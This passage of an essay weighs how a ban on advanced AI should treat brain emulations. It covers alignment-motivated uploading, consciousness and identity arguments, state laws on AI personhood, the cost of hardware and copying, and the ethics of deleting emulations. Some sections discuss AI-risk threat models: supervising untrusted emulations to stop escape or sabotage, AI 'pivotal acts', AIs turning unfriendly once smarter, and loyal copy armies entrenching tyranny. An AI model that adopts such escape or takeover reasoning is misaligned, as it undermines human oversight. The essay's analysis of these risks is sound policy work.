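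But Yudkowsky still entertains the idea of emulation. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) covered an online debate in which he discussed it with Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap. According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unsigned summary of the debate, Sandberg proposed emulation as a slow and expensive alternative to current AI, and Yudkowsky was fairly receptive. He imagined a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploads who would modify one of the group, observe the changes and carefully work their way up until they could solve alignment.

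A permanent ban that forbade emulation would therefore rule out a way forward that two of the best-known supporters of a ban have wanted to keep open. Exempting unmodified emulations would only partly preserve it, because a faithful copy of an alignment researcher is no cleverer than the original, and the plans all need enhancement, extra copies or extra speed. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion of David Dalrymple's plan to upload people by 2040, describes the attraction as running alignment researchers faster. It also suggests that an upload might come with a better guarantee of alignment than a language model.

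Most of the wider benefits that people expect from emulations also depend on copying and speed. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about "digital people" on his blog Cold Takes, expects them to bring unprecedented economic growth because they could be copied like any software and run much faster than humans. He also expects a leap in social science, since people could make copies of themselves to find out how different choices and surroundings affected them. One ordinary emulation would still give researchers a starting point, because they need an emulated person before they can test whether a small enhancement changes that person's values.

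An older proposal uses AI to create emulations. Some writers on AI risk suggested that a limited AI's "pivotal act", a single decisive act that would end the danger, might be to upload researchers. In one version, the AI builds a scanning system that learns to copy living tissue, starting with samples that contain no brain cells. People then test the system on increasingly complex animals before using it on humans, without the AI's involvement. Salamon mentions a similar sequence, in which a partly controlled AGI makes emulations, which then make a more sophisticated AGI.

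Either plan would break a ban at its first step, which is to build the AI it forbids. People would also have to trust emulations produced by a system they didn't trust. But the proposals show that their supporters consider an emulated researcher much safer than an AI of similar ability.

### Why a copied person might not be trustworthy

People treat each other tolerably well partly because they have roughly equal power. Someone who is only an unpleasant neighbour might do monstrous things as an emperor. Almost all the evidence that human values are safe comes from people whom others could stop, so it is weak evidence of how a person would behave if nobody could stop them. Some people are also cruel under any conditions, and a perfect emulation of such a person would be cruel too.

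The usual reply is to choose people carefully. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that humans have a chance of telling which people are kind and which are somewhat sociopathic. For enhanced researchers, it recommends choosing visibly altruistic candidates, enhancing them slowly and surrounding them with a well-designed institution, and it accepts that worrying about a power grab is entirely reasonable. These precautions would also help with emulations, if the people in charge took them.

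The first people to be emulated might not be chosen for kindness. Early volunteers will be dying or unusually committed to something. An unmodified emulation needs 44,000 to 62,500 H100 chips, which at $2 an hour each would cost roughly $88,000 to $125,000 an hour, or $770 million to $1.1 billion a year. At those prices, the first emulated person will be very rich or backed by a government or a large company.

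Choosing the right person doesn't help if the emulation is somebody slightly different. The rules for how neurons pass signals from moment to moment seem to tolerate error fairly well, since people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The slower rules, which govern how connections change over hours and days, are much more sensitive to chemistry. Common antidepressants alter how people process emotion, and benzodiazepines impair the formation of memories. A difference of one amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects how people think.

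An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might start out as the right person and slowly change, like someone who has taken a drug for years. Larger errors could push it into states that no living brain can reach, with effects nobody can predict. Interviews in the first week would probably miss a slow change. With no living original for comparison, friends and family would have to rely on their memories of the person.

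Even a perfect model of a brain might not produce a stable person, because many sane people might not stay sane in the emulation's position. It would wake up to learn that its body was dead and that a company could switch it off, and it would have only the senses that the engineers had managed to connect.

In *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* (2012), Carl Shulman expects the early versions to be worse than this. They might resemble brain-damaged amnesiacs whom engineers have gradually altered, often in novel ways, to make them more productive. A company or state that waited for trustworthy emulations would risk losing an enormous advantage to a rival that didn't. Shulman proposes having the untrusted emulations work on building trustworthy ones while humans supervise them to prevent escape or sabotage. The supervisors would slow the work because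 they think at human speed, but he argues that it would still go much faster than if humans did it alone.

A ban would ease the problem Shulman describes. If no rival may legally deploy a half-working emulation, nobody has to hurry, and the enforcer can insist that laboratories wait. An exemption for unmodified emulations would still face a difficulty, because the first program a laboratory wanted to register might be the kind he describes, an amnesiac that engineers have altered to work harder, and so already modified.

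### Are AI systems easier to check?

Some sceptics doubt that an emulation would be more trustworthy than an AI. They point out that researchers can see far more of what happens inside a language model than inside a brain, and that developers will have put much more effort into designing, aligning and testing their models. They add that humans aren't especially trustworthy, and that even a perfect emulation would live in circumstances no human has ever faced. They also doubt that an emulation would reveal much about human values that researchers couldn't learn more easily by interviewing people.

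This is partly right. An emulation's operator could read the strength of every connection, but at present nobody could say what most of them meant. Unlike a living person, however, an emulation could be restarted from a saved state. Salamon points out that one could test it repeatedly from the same state and so learn how it behaves under many conditions. She adds that moral objections might prevent this, and they probably should in many cases.

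Being easy to inspect also helps less when the system is smarter than its inspectors. In the debate with Sandberg, Yudkowsky compared research on the inner workings of AI to a clever game against an alien, in which the human player has learned to read the alien's mind but the alien is smarter and keeps getting smarter. An unmodified emulation of an ordinary adult is no smarter than the people watching it. Stellar Moments also quotes Yudkowsky's view that "a lot of humans start out friendly", whereas an AI that says the right things today may not stay on our side once it is vastly smarter.

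The sceptics also ask whether emulations would be a better tool than AI for getting through the arrival of superintelligence when both are available, which isn't the question an enforcer faces. They have good reasons to say no, including cost, since a senior professional costs about $200 an hour and an emulation would cost several hundred times as much. Under a ban, advanced AI isn't available, and the enforcer has to decide whether an emulation poses the danger that justified banning AI. A program about as trustworthy as an ordinary person doesn't. The sceptics' argument therefore gives little reason to make emulation a crime, even though it is a good reason not to spend billions on it as a rescue plan.

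### Hardware and theft

Sandberg, a longtime advocate of emulation, examined its dangers with the technologist Peter Eckersley in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014). They conclude that the risk probably depends on the order in which the research leading up to emulation happens, and they tie it closely to computer security. Emulation generally looks safer to them if it arrives sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They also suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because the first emulations would then be more numerous.

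This is a problem for a long ban. If governments forbid emulation for fifty years and then allow it, the first emulations will run on much better hardware than they would have otherwise, unless the ban has also slowed progress in chips. Scher and colleagues' agreement would try to slow it, since it restricts not only large clusters but also research into more powerful or more efficient AI chips.

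Eckersley and Sandberg argue that emulation is comparatively safe if owners can protect their processor time as property, but likely to destabilise world politics if processor time is easy to steal. They tentatively favour open research and open-source software because they think the computers running emulations can probably be kept secure, but if deep insecurity is unavoidable, openness may make things worse.

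An unmodified emulation would be hard to steal at first. Its stored state would fill about 3.5 to 5 petabytes, which would take three to five days to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection. The thief would then need tens of thousands of chips to run it, while inspectors watched every large cluster. Both obstacles would get smaller as hardware improved. Even if the emulated person is decent, the emulation stays a single copy only as long as its operator can guard the file.

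### One copy at human speed

As long as its operator guards it, a single emulation running at human speed is far safer than the AI a ban is meant to stop. The argument from unequal power mostly fails here, because the emulation has less power than the person it was copied from. It has no body of its own, depends on its operator for electricity, and can't move anywhere that lacks a suitable supercomputer. Salamon warns that emulation isn't a stable state, since emulated researchers could design AGI faster than human ones. But one emulation at human speed adds only one researcher, and the ban would forbid that researcher, like everyone else, to build AGI.

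A cruel person's emulation is no more dangerous than the person was, and most countries let cruel people live and punish them for what they do. Rulers are an exception. Old age has ended many dictatorships, but an emulated dictator wouldn't age, which would make him more dangerous even if he ran at normal speed and was never copied. Salamon counts potential immortality among the advantages of emulations, because they might take a longer view and run fewer risks, but that is less reassuring in a tyrant. This danger would justify keeping emulations out of high office, but not banning all of them.

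Small errors in the model are just as dangerous in an unmodified emulation, because the danger doesn't depend on speed or the number of copies. A single disturbed emulation is mainly a danger to itself and to anyone who relies on its judgement, which makes it a much smaller threat than a superintelligence with bad goals. An enforcer could reasonably ask for a long period of observation before anyone gave an emulation serious responsibility. But at human speed, observing five years of its behaviour would take five years, and the computing alone would cost roughly $4 billion to $5.5 billion. Running the emulation faster would shorten the test, but it would then be a modified emulation.

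## Is an emulation a person whom a ban would wrong?

An enforcer might accept that a single emulation running at human speed is harmless and still shut it down, because the ban's wording covers it. Whether shutting it down would wrong anybody depends on whether an emulation is a person.

Asking whether an emulation is "really a person" could mean asking whether it is conscious, whether it is the same person as the one whose brain was scanned, or whether the law should give it a person's rights. The answers can differ. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) imagines a twin who matches you molecule for molecule. The twin isn't you, because if someone kills you and spares the twin, you are still dead. But killing the twin would also be murder. Similarly, an emulation could be a new person, not the one who died, and still have as strong a claim as anyone not to be killed.

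### Would it be conscious?

A being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. To argue that an emulation would be conscious, Chalmers imagines making one gradually inside a living head. Suppose a surgeon replaces one neuron with a tiny device that turns the same inputs into the same outputs. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals as before, so they behave as before. The surgeon then replaces the other neurons one at a time until no original ones are left. At every stage the patient behaves normally and claims to be conscious.

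As the neurons are replaced, the patient's consciousness must vanish suddenly, fade gradually or stay. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would end a full mental life. The surgeon could instead replace that neuron piece by piece, and then a single piece would have to make the difference, which Chalmers finds extremely unlikely. If it faded, the patient would at some stage see only in black and white, say, but still describe colours and believe that nothing had changed. Chalmers thinks this is implausible too, because a conscious person would be deeply out of touch with their own experience. He concludes that consciousness most likely stays throughout, and that the fully replaced brain is conscious.

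Nobody would make a real emulation this way, but that doesn't matter to Chalmers. He thinks consciousness depends on a system's pattern of cause and effect, not on what the system is made of, so a scanned copy with the same pattern would have the same experiences.

The argument assumes that a device can reproduce everything a neuron contributes, and nobody has shown that one can. It also relies heavily on the idea that people can't be badly wrong about their own experience. Such mistakes happen, since people with Anton syndrome are blind and insist that they can see. But they have brain damage, and a simple eye test reveals their blindness, while the patient in the thought experiment would pass any test.

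The philosopher John Searle denied that running a program could be enough to produce a mind. In his 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the symbols. His answers are perfect, but he understands none of them, and Searle argued that a computer is in the same position. He also considered a case much closer to emulation, in which the man works a system of water pipes whose valves stand for the connections in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle thought there would still be no understanding, because the pipes copy the order in which neurons fire but not the brain's power to produce a mind. He saw consciousness as a biological process like digestion, so he thought simulating a brain would no more produce consciousness than simulating a stomach would digest food.

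Searle later accepted that fading is possible, which Chalmers finds very hard to believe. Searle described a patient who is going blind during the replacement and wants to say so, but hears his own voice report that he sees a red object.

Chalmers agrees with Searle that a simulation loses some properties, since a simulated rainstorm isn't wet, but says it keeps others, since a simulated computer is a computer. They disagree about which kind of property consciousness is. Chalmers admits that nobody knows how silicon could be conscious, but points out that the same is true of neurons.

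Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, also implies that an emulation on ordinary chips wouldn't be conscious, but for a different reason. The theory equates consciousness with how strongly the parts of a physical system affect each other as a whole, beyond what they do separately, a quantity called Φ (phi). Only physical causes count, so the program makes no difference. Neurons affect each other directly, through trillions of connections. In a conventional computer, each transistor affects only a few others, and the wiring is the same whether the machine is emulating a person or running a spreadsheet. Supporters of the theory therefore expect such a machine to have almost no Φ, however accurate the emulation.

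They do allow that hardware could be conscious if its physical parts were connected as neurons are. Chalmers's patient might therefore stay conscious with the devices in place, but lose consciousness if somebody moved the same computation to a data centre. An enforcer who accepted the theory would have to examine the chips, and could ignore the quality of the scan. But the theory is highly contested, partly because it implies that some simple grids of logic gates would be conscious while doing nothing intelligent.

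No test can settle whether an emulation is conscious, because an accurate one would say it was even if it wasn't. Its claim is still better evidence than a chatbot's, because the emulation runs a copy of the mechanism that made the original person talk about feelings, whereas a chatbot learned to talk about them from human writing.

In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Sandberg proposes that people assume any emulated brain could have the same mental properties as the original, and treat it accordingly. Being needlessly kind to a program does little harm compared with mistreating somebody who can suffer. His rule also covers animals, so it would protect an emulated mouse long before anyone could emulate a human.

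### Would it be the same person?

How an emulation came to exist may not affect whether it is conscious, but it might affect whether it is the same person as the original. Chalmers sets out two arguments with opposite conclusions.

In the pessimistic argument, a harmless scanner copies Dave while he sleeps. Biological Dave wakes up in bed and digital Dave in a computer. It is natural to think that the one in bed is Dave, with Dave's house and friends, and that the other is a copy. If the copy isn't Dave while the original is alive, it is hard to see how killing the original could turn the copy into him.

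In the optimistic argument, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with silicon each month for 100 months. No single operation seems to kill him, since replacing 1% of someone's brain shouldn't turn them into someone else. So he is still Dave at the end. The surgeons could make the same replacements over hours, then minutes, then seconds. If he survives all of those, he should also survive having his whole brain replaced at once.

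There are three main kinds of theory about what it takes for a person to survive.

| Theory of identity | What survival requires | Is the emulation of a dead person still that person? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | The same living brain or organism | No |
| Psychological | The right continuity of memories and other mental states | Probably, if the emulation is conscious |
| Closest continuer | Being the later individual most closely related to the original | Probably, since there is no better candidate |

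On a closest-continuer theory, digital Dave is Dave only if biological Dave is dead. That answers the pessimistic argument, but it makes your survival depend on whether somebody else exists. Chalmers prefers a different reply, in which Dave splits in two and survives, in the sense that matters, as both. Chalmers thinks a pessimist's best response to the optimistic argument is that the gradual steps themselves preserve a person's identity, as they may for a ship whose planks are replaced one by one. He leans towards optimism but would hesitate before undergoing a destructive scan.

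That hesitation matters for the emulations a ban is likely to affect. Technicians would make them by slicing a dead brain, with no gradual transition, so the optimistic argument applies to them only if its most doubtful step is sound.

Most philosophers are more pessimistic about uploading than Chalmers is. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 1,000 philosophers answered a question on whether someone whose brain is replaced with a digital emulation survives or dies. Of these, 54.2% accepted or leaned towards death, 27.5% chose survival, and 18.4% gave some other answer. The split was closer for a teleporter that rebuilds the traveller from new matter, with 40.1% for death and 35.2% for survival. Some philosophers therefore seem to think that a person would survive teleportation but not uploading.

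These figures show little about how an enforcer should treat an emulation, because a philosopher who answered "death" might think either that the emulation has no experiences or that it is a new, conscious person. Deleting it is harmless only on the first view. Identity matters for other questions, such as whether the emulation owns the original's house, is still married, or can go to prison for the original's crimes.

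### Would the law treat it as a person?

Kamil Muzyka's *The Right to be Uploaded* (2013) compares uploading to euthanasia, which some countries allow, and calls the status of the resulting "entity" the main legal issue. His paper *The Outline of Personhood Law Regarding Artificial Intelligences and Emulated Human Entities* (2014) considers the consequences of granting personhood rights to both AIs and emulations. The best argument for an emulation's rights is that it copies someone who had them. That argument doesn't apply to an ordinary AI, though it still makes sense to consider the two together.

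Legal personhood has never required being human. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman 2026) describes two leading theories. The orthodox theory counts anything with legal rights or duties as a legal person, so corporations, ships and municipalities can qualify. The bundle theory treats personhood as a cluster of particular rights and duties, such as fundamental rights and liability for harm. A legislature could make an emulation a legal person under either theory without settling whether it is conscious or whose life it continues.

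Some American states have moved in the other direction. In *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, Alexander and Caviola (2026) count four that have banned AI personhood: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Liebman points out that North Dakota's legislators removed the prohibition before passing their bill, leaving only a general definition of "person". Tennessee's law is also a definition, though it explicitly excludes AI.

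Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) bars courts, the legislature and other public bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for eleven kinds of thing, including "artificial intelligence", "an inanimate object", weather and plants. The statute doesn't define artificial intelligence, so an emulation's lawyer could argue, as under the Sanders and Casar bill, that only the hardware is artificial. The state could reply that the emulation is an inanimate object. That term fits the computer, but it is an odd description of an emulation that can ask a court for help.

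Utah also defines "human being" as a member of *Homo sapiens*, but this definition doesn't exclude emulations. The term appears only in the last item on the list, which covers other members of a "taxonomic domain", the broadest grouping in biology, and an emulation doesn't belong to a domain because it isn't an organism. Its lawyer would have an arguable case but would probably lose. The result in Idaho would probably be similar, because Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) also lists "artificial intelligence" and "inanimate objects" without defining either.

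Tennessee's law of April 2026 leaves much less room for argument. According to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, the state code's definition of "person" now excludes artificial intelligence, a computer algorithm, "a software program", computer hardware and any type of machine. An emulation is a software program, whatever else it may be. Laws that protect "persons" from violence would therefore not protect it, and deleting it would at most count as destroying somebody's property.

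LegiList's *SB 837* records that the bill originally also excluded software from the terms "life" and "natural person", and defined a natural person as a living member of *Homo sapiens*. A Senate amendment removed those provisions. The final law controls only one word in Tennessee's code, so the state could still pass a separate statute protecting emulations, and the definition can't determine who counts as a person under the US Constitution.

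Nothing suggests that the legislators were thinking about copies of people. The Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) lists the sponsors' worries in its title. Supporters of similar bills also fear that companies will blame their software for the harm it does. That fear is reasonable, but it doesn't justify denying an emulation every right. Employers are often liable for what their human staff do at work, and the law could hold an emulation's operator liable too.

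Ohio's *H. B. No. 469*, which hadn't become law by September 2026, would cover emulations even more clearly. It defines AI as any software, machine or system "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions". According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), the bill also declares that no AI system shall be considered conscious. If enacted, it would settle in Ohio law a question that Searle and Chalmers left unresolved.

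None of the state laws and bills that The Regulatory Review examined has an expiry date or requires legislators to consider new science. A court could still strike down one of the laws. In its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), the Nonhuman Rights Project, which seeks legal rights for animals, calls Utah's law "vague and unconstitutional on its face". The case was still pending in June 2026.

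### Forbidding, suspending and deleting

A ban could stop people from making emulations, pause the ones that exist or destroy them. A ban that only stops people from making them wrongs no emulation, because the ones it prevents never exist. Creating one might be the greater wrong. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a world that bans the most advanced AI after a series of disasters in the 2030s. By 2080 a company has turned to brain emulation, which the ban allows. Its product, Emma, starts as a blend of thousands of brain scans and needs millions of simulated years of trial and error before she can think coherently. The company then deceives her, erases her memories and deletes copies of her until she behaves as it wants.

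Emma isn't a copy of any one person, and most of this wouldn't happen to an unmodified emulation. But an unmodified emulation could still be confined, put to work without pay or deleted, and emulations from earlier failed attempts might have suffered. Bradley and Saad conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating such minds, and that people should delay until they have resolved the ethical problems. Their argument supports a moratorium better than a permanent ban, which would still apply after people had resolved those problems.

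The people who could lose from a ban on creating emulations are those who want to be emulated. If the psychological theory of personal identity is right, the ban denies a dying woman a treatment that might have saved her, whereas on the biological theory it denies her only a digital twin. A temporary ban would harm her less on either view, because technicians could preserve her brain and scan it after the ban ended.

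To suspend an emulation, the enforcer stops the program and saves its complete state. When the program restarts, the person carries on from the same moment, as if waking from an anaesthetic. At an assumed $20 per terabyte, storing the 5 petabytes would cost about $100,000, roughly the price of running the emulation for an hour. Suspension still does harm, since the emulation would probably be frightened beforehand and could wake to find that friends had aged or died. But suspension is reversible as long as the saved file survives.

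If emulations are conscious, deleting one, as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act might require, is very close to killing someone. Deletion stops the emulation and destroys its saved state. The original scan might still exist, but it records the person as they were at death. If the emulation had run for five years, restarting from the scan wouldn't restore the memories and friendships it had formed in that time.

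### Which mistake is worse?

Caution about emulations conflicts with caution about AI. An enforcer that can't tell whether a program is an emulation or a forbidden AI might delete a person or leave a dangerous AI running.

One way to compare these mistakes is to multiply the harm of each by its probability. Suppose the enforcer is 90% sure that the program is a conscious person, and counts deleting a person as one death. Deletion then has an expected cost of 0.9 deaths. Suppose also that there is some chance, *q*, that leaving the program running leads to the death of all 8 billion people alive. Letting it run has an expected cost of *q* × 8 billion deaths. The two are equal when

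*q* = 0.9 ÷ 8,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in 9 billion

The calculation favours deletion at any probability above that tiny threshold. Doubts about consciousness make little difference. The Regulatory Review cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30% that AI systems will have some form of "inner experience" within a decade. A sceptic who used 30% for the emulation would reduce the expected harm of deletion from 0.9 deaths to 0.3. That threefold change is small compared with the disagreement over *q*, since estimates can easily differ by a factor of a million and each is multiplied by 8 billion. Counting the future generations that extinction would prevent strengthens the case for deletion further.

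The enforcer could also suspend the emulation. Suppose a pause of a few years harms the person 5% as much as death, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody steals the saved file and runs it. The expected harms, measured in deaths, are then as follows.

| Chance that running the program kills everyone | Let it run | Suspend it | Delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 8.05 | 0.9 |
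| 1 in a billion | 8 | 0.053 | 0.9 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.008 | 0.045 | 0.9 |

Deletion is the best choice in the top row, suspension in the middle row and letting the program run in the bottom row. Suspension would also be best in the top row if the chance of theft fell below about 1 in 9,400. The enforcer could reduce that chance by keeping the file offline, encrypting it and dividing the key among several countries.

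The table also makes deletion look better than it is, because it assumes that deletion removes the danger completely. If the laboratory still has the scan or the original code, somebody could rebuild the program. An enforcer that followed the calculation strictly would also have to destroy the scan, the code, and any notes that would help someone recreate them.

No one can measure the difference between a risk of one in a billion and one in a trillion, so whoever supplies the estimate in effect makes the decision. The calculation could also justify killing a skilled virologist, since she might have more than a 1 in 9 billion chance of causing a pandemic that kills everyone, but killing her would still be murder. Bradley and Saad consider whether Emma's makers could plead self-defence, and they liken destroying her to assassinating innocent scientists for what they might be able to do. They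 add that the makers can't plead self-defence against a danger they knowingly created. An enforcer didn't create the danger, so only the comparison with the scientists counts against it.

The comparison with the virologist works only if the enforcer knows it has found a person. An unidentified program might be a trained AI posing as an emulation, and then the risk could be far higher than one in a million. Suspension is most useful in this case, because the enforcer can check the program's origins while it isn't running. It could compare the file with the scan images and any brain tissue the laboratory kept. If the evidence shows that the program is a faithful copy of an ordinary adult, the person is about as dangerous as any other adult, and the enforcer no longer has a good reason to keep them switched off. The 5% in the table applies only if somebody restarts the program within a few years.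 If nobody ever does, the person loses as much as they would if the enforcer deleted them.

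## What changes when an emulation is sped up, copied or edited?

An unmodified emulation is fairly safe because humans can keep up with it, there is only one of it, and its values come from a known person. Running it faster leaves everyone else less time to react. Copying it can give one person the power of many, and editing it can change the values that made it trustworthy. An enforcer that exempted unmodified emulations would therefore need separate reasons to allow faster, copied or edited ones.

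### Speed

The detailed brain model from Zanichelli and colleagues advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, or 100 microseconds. A computer that runs it at human speed has 100 microseconds to finish each step. At *N* times human speed, it has

100 ÷ *N* microseconds per step

The computer must finish each step before it starts the next, because what each neuron does next depends on the signals it has just received. On a machine with 20,000 H100 chips, each chip would handle about 4.3 million of the brain's 86 billion neurons, and updating them would take about 11 microseconds per step. The chips would also need time to send each other signals and to update the connections that receive them.

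| Speed relative to a human | Time per step | Time left after updating the neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 microseconds | 89 microseconds |
| 5 | 20 microseconds | 9 microseconds |
| 10 | 10 microseconds | None |
| 100 | 1 microsecond | None |
| 1,000 | 0.1 microseconds | None |

So 5 times human speed looks feasible on this hardware, and 10 times doesn't.

An unmodified emulation needs at least 44,000 chips to store all its connections, so a machine with 20,000 is too small. On 44,000 H100s, 5 times human speed is a generous ceiling because of how fast the chips can move data to and from memory. Updating the neurons seems fast enough for 10 times human speed, since each chip would have fewer neurons than in the smaller machine and could finish in about 5 microseconds. But each signal that reaches a connection also makes a chip read and rewrite about 64 bytes. If every connection receives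 one signal a second, the machine has to move about 11 petabytes a second at human speed and 109 petabytes a second at 10 times human speed. In theory the chips can move 132 petabytes a second, but programs that jump around in memory, as brain simulations do, usually manage only 10% to 30% of the maximum. Even 5 times human speed would take about 41% of it.

Nobody has come close to running a human brain emulation faster than real time. In 2024, a simulation of 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics chips took about two minutes to simulate one second of activity.

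The best-known writers on emulation consider far greater speeds. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes a future society in which the typical emulation thinks about 1,000 times faster than a human. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) considers an emulation running 10,000 times faster than a human brain, which could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and another running a million times faster.

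Both refer to future hardware, and electronic signals travel far faster than nerve signals. But at 1,000 times human speed, a step lasts 0.1 microseconds, in which light travels 30 metres. At a million times, light travels only 3 centimetres per step, so the computer would have to be small as well as fast. However, signals between distant parts of a real brain take several milliseconds to arrive, so distant chips could exchange them less often than every step.

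In the most promising hardware, each neuron would be a physical circuit, and the memory for each connection would sit beside the circuit that uses it. Heidelberg University's BrainScaleS-2 chip already has electronic neurons that run about 1,000 times faster than living ones. But each chip has only 512 neurons, so a human brain would need 168 million chips, and the neurons are probably too simple for an emulation. The ceiling of 5 comes from chips designed for language models, so the drafters of a permanent ban should expect it to rise.

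Fast emulations might also help to make computers faster. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) describes an argument for a "speed explosion". Suppose that chip designers double computing speed every two years, and that they are themselves programs running on the latest chips. The first doubling takes two years, but the designers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The total time stays below four years, however many doublings there are. Physical limits would eventually end this process. A ban that also restricted chip research, as Scher and colleagues' agreement does, could prevent it from starting.

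At 5 times human speed, an emulation does 40 hours of work during its supervisor's eight-hour day, then has 80 hours to itself while the supervisor is home for 16. This is awkward but manageable, since many managers check on their staff only once a week. At 1,000 times human speed, the same night would last almost two years for the emulation. If a government took six months to respond to a new danger, the faster emulation would have 500 years to prepare, compared with two and a half years for the slower one.

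Running an emulation faster also makes the character checks used to approve it go out of date sooner. People's values change over decades, and at five times human speed an emulation lives through fifty years in ten. Much of that time might be lonely, because an hour's conversation with a human friend would last five hours for the emulation.

### Copies

Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World* points out that if emulations can be sped up and copied, a single one could become a vast population of very fast thinkers. A thousand copies of one person, each running at 5 times human speed, would live through 5,000 person-years every year. If they all worked, they would replace about 5,000 human workers.

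A thousand copies, at 20,000 chips each, would need 20 million H100-equivalents. The world had about 20.2 million in operation on 31 March 2026, according to *Largest AI Data Center*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI. Copies that kept all their connections would need far more.

| Each copy | Chips per copy | Chips for 1,000 copies | Share of world capacity, March 2026 | Cost per year at $2 per chip-hour |
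|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many weak connections deleted | 20,000 | 20 million | 99% | $350 billion |
| All connections, mostly in 16-bit numbers | 44,000 | 44 million | 218% | $770 billion |
| All connections, in 32-bit numbers | 62,500 | 62.5 million | 309% | $1.1 trillion |

These shares are approximate, because *AI Chip Sales* by Epoch AI defines an H100-equivalent by how many 8-bit operations a chip can perform, whereas memory capacity is more likely to limit an emulation. They also go out of date quickly, since Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing stock tripled in 2025. At that rate, it would have passed 40 million H100-equivalents by December 2026. A ban would probably stop this growth and might reverse it.

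No single site could hold a thousand copies. Epoch AI lists Meta's Prometheus as the largest data centre in May 2026, with about 760,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 17 copies that keep all their connections. The largest site it projects for the start of 2028 would hold 84. Copies don't need to exchange signals every 100 microseconds, as the parts of one brain do, so the operator could spread them over many sites, but inspectors would be able to see every site.

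Even the cheapest copies would cost about 175 times as much as 5,000 senior professionals. Anyone willing to pay that would want something they couldn't hire, such as 5,000 years of work from one brilliant weapons designer, or a staff whose loyalty was certain.

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considers how certain an emulation's loyalty could be. He argues that copies of one person could act as a single coordinated body. Their operator would first save the person's state when they were rested, focused and loyal. It would then test copies of that state exhaustively, with psychological examinations, staged temptations and direct inspection of the software. After that, it could start as many copies as it liked, all with the same goals.

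Ordinarily the copies would diverge as they had different experiences. Shulman's solution is to let each one work for a short time, then delete it and replace it with a fresh copy of the saved state. This works only if the copies agree, so the operator would choose someone who cared more about the group's aims than about their own continued existence. Shulman thinks such people exist. Some believe that survival matters only in that it gives them a psychological successor, so for them deletion might be no worse than forgetting an evening. Others are like a soldier who would die for her country, and might do so any number of times if another copy would carry on her life.

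A government could use such copies to staff an entire army, police force and bureaucracy, and Shulman imagines as many as one copy for every resident. They could uphold a liberal constitution or make a tyranny permanent. They might also be more willing to fight. Shulman describes two countries with weapons of mass destruction, each able to destroy the other in a surprise attack but certain to lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. Ordinary people would each face a 90% chance of dying, but a group of copies that deletes and replaces its members every day could treat the loss as a temporary shortage of hardware.

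Hanson disagrees with much of this in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply on his blog. He observes that both evolution and human organisations produce strong loyalty in small groups but much less in large ones, which suggests that shared values are hard to maintain. Copies that do different jobs also learn different things, and there may be no way to merge what they've learned into one mind. An operator that kept resetting all its copies to a single state would lose much of this knowledge and fall behind in innovation. He adds that property rights, contracts and trade already provide most of the benefits of cooperation. Hanson concludes that emulations might form somewhat larger organisations than humans do, but he sees no reason to expect one to take over the world.

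Hanson is probably right about the economy as a whole, where adapting to many different tasks matters a lot. His reply is less reassuring about guards and secret police, whose work needs less innovation and more obedience. Dictators depend on the cooperation of many people, and some have fallen because soldiers refused to shoot. If the soldiers were a few hundred copies of one loyal man, they would probably all obey. Copying also makes disloyalty more dangerous, because an argument or bribe that persuaded one copy to break the ban would probably persuade the rest.

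Copying also causes problems for any rule that counts people. Elections, for example, rely on nobody being able to produce a thousand adult voters overnight. If each copy had a vote, a company could win a town's election by starting enough of them. If all the copies shared one vote, the rule would make sense at first but become steadily less fair, because at 5 times human speed each copy would gain a decade of separate experience in two years. Copying would complicate criminal law too. If one copy committed a crime after the split, the others would be innocent, even though each might have done the same in its place.

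Short-lived copies are an even harder case. Suppose an operator runs a thousand copies at human speed, and deletes and replaces each one every hour. If each copy is a separate person, the operator kills 24,000 people a day. If they are all one person, the law treats a workforce of a thousand as a single employee. Which description is right depends on disputed theories of identity. The copies' consent settles less than it seems to, because the operator chose them for their willingness to consent.

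Even counting copies takes some care. A rule against having two copies of an emulation's file would forbid backups, which are a sensible precaution. A rule that counted only running copies would allow backups, but engineers sometimes run two identical computers in step to catch errors by comparing their results. An emulation run this way might be two people having exactly the same thoughts or one person with spare hardware.

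### Edits

Many edits would be easy to defend. Suppose an emulated woman, scanned at seventy, has epilepsy and depression, and her engineers offer her a series of changes.

| Edit | Why it seems acceptable if the engineers have made the one above |
|---|---|
| Stop the runaway firing that causes her seizures | A drug could have done the same for her living brain |
| Lift her depression by adjusting how her neurons respond to serotonin | This treats an illness too |
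| Restore her memory to what it was at thirty | Losing it was a harm, even if doctors don't call it a disease |
| Give her as good a memory as any human has had | Some people are born with one |
| Let her hold eight things in mind at once instead of seven | Ordinary people differ by more than this |
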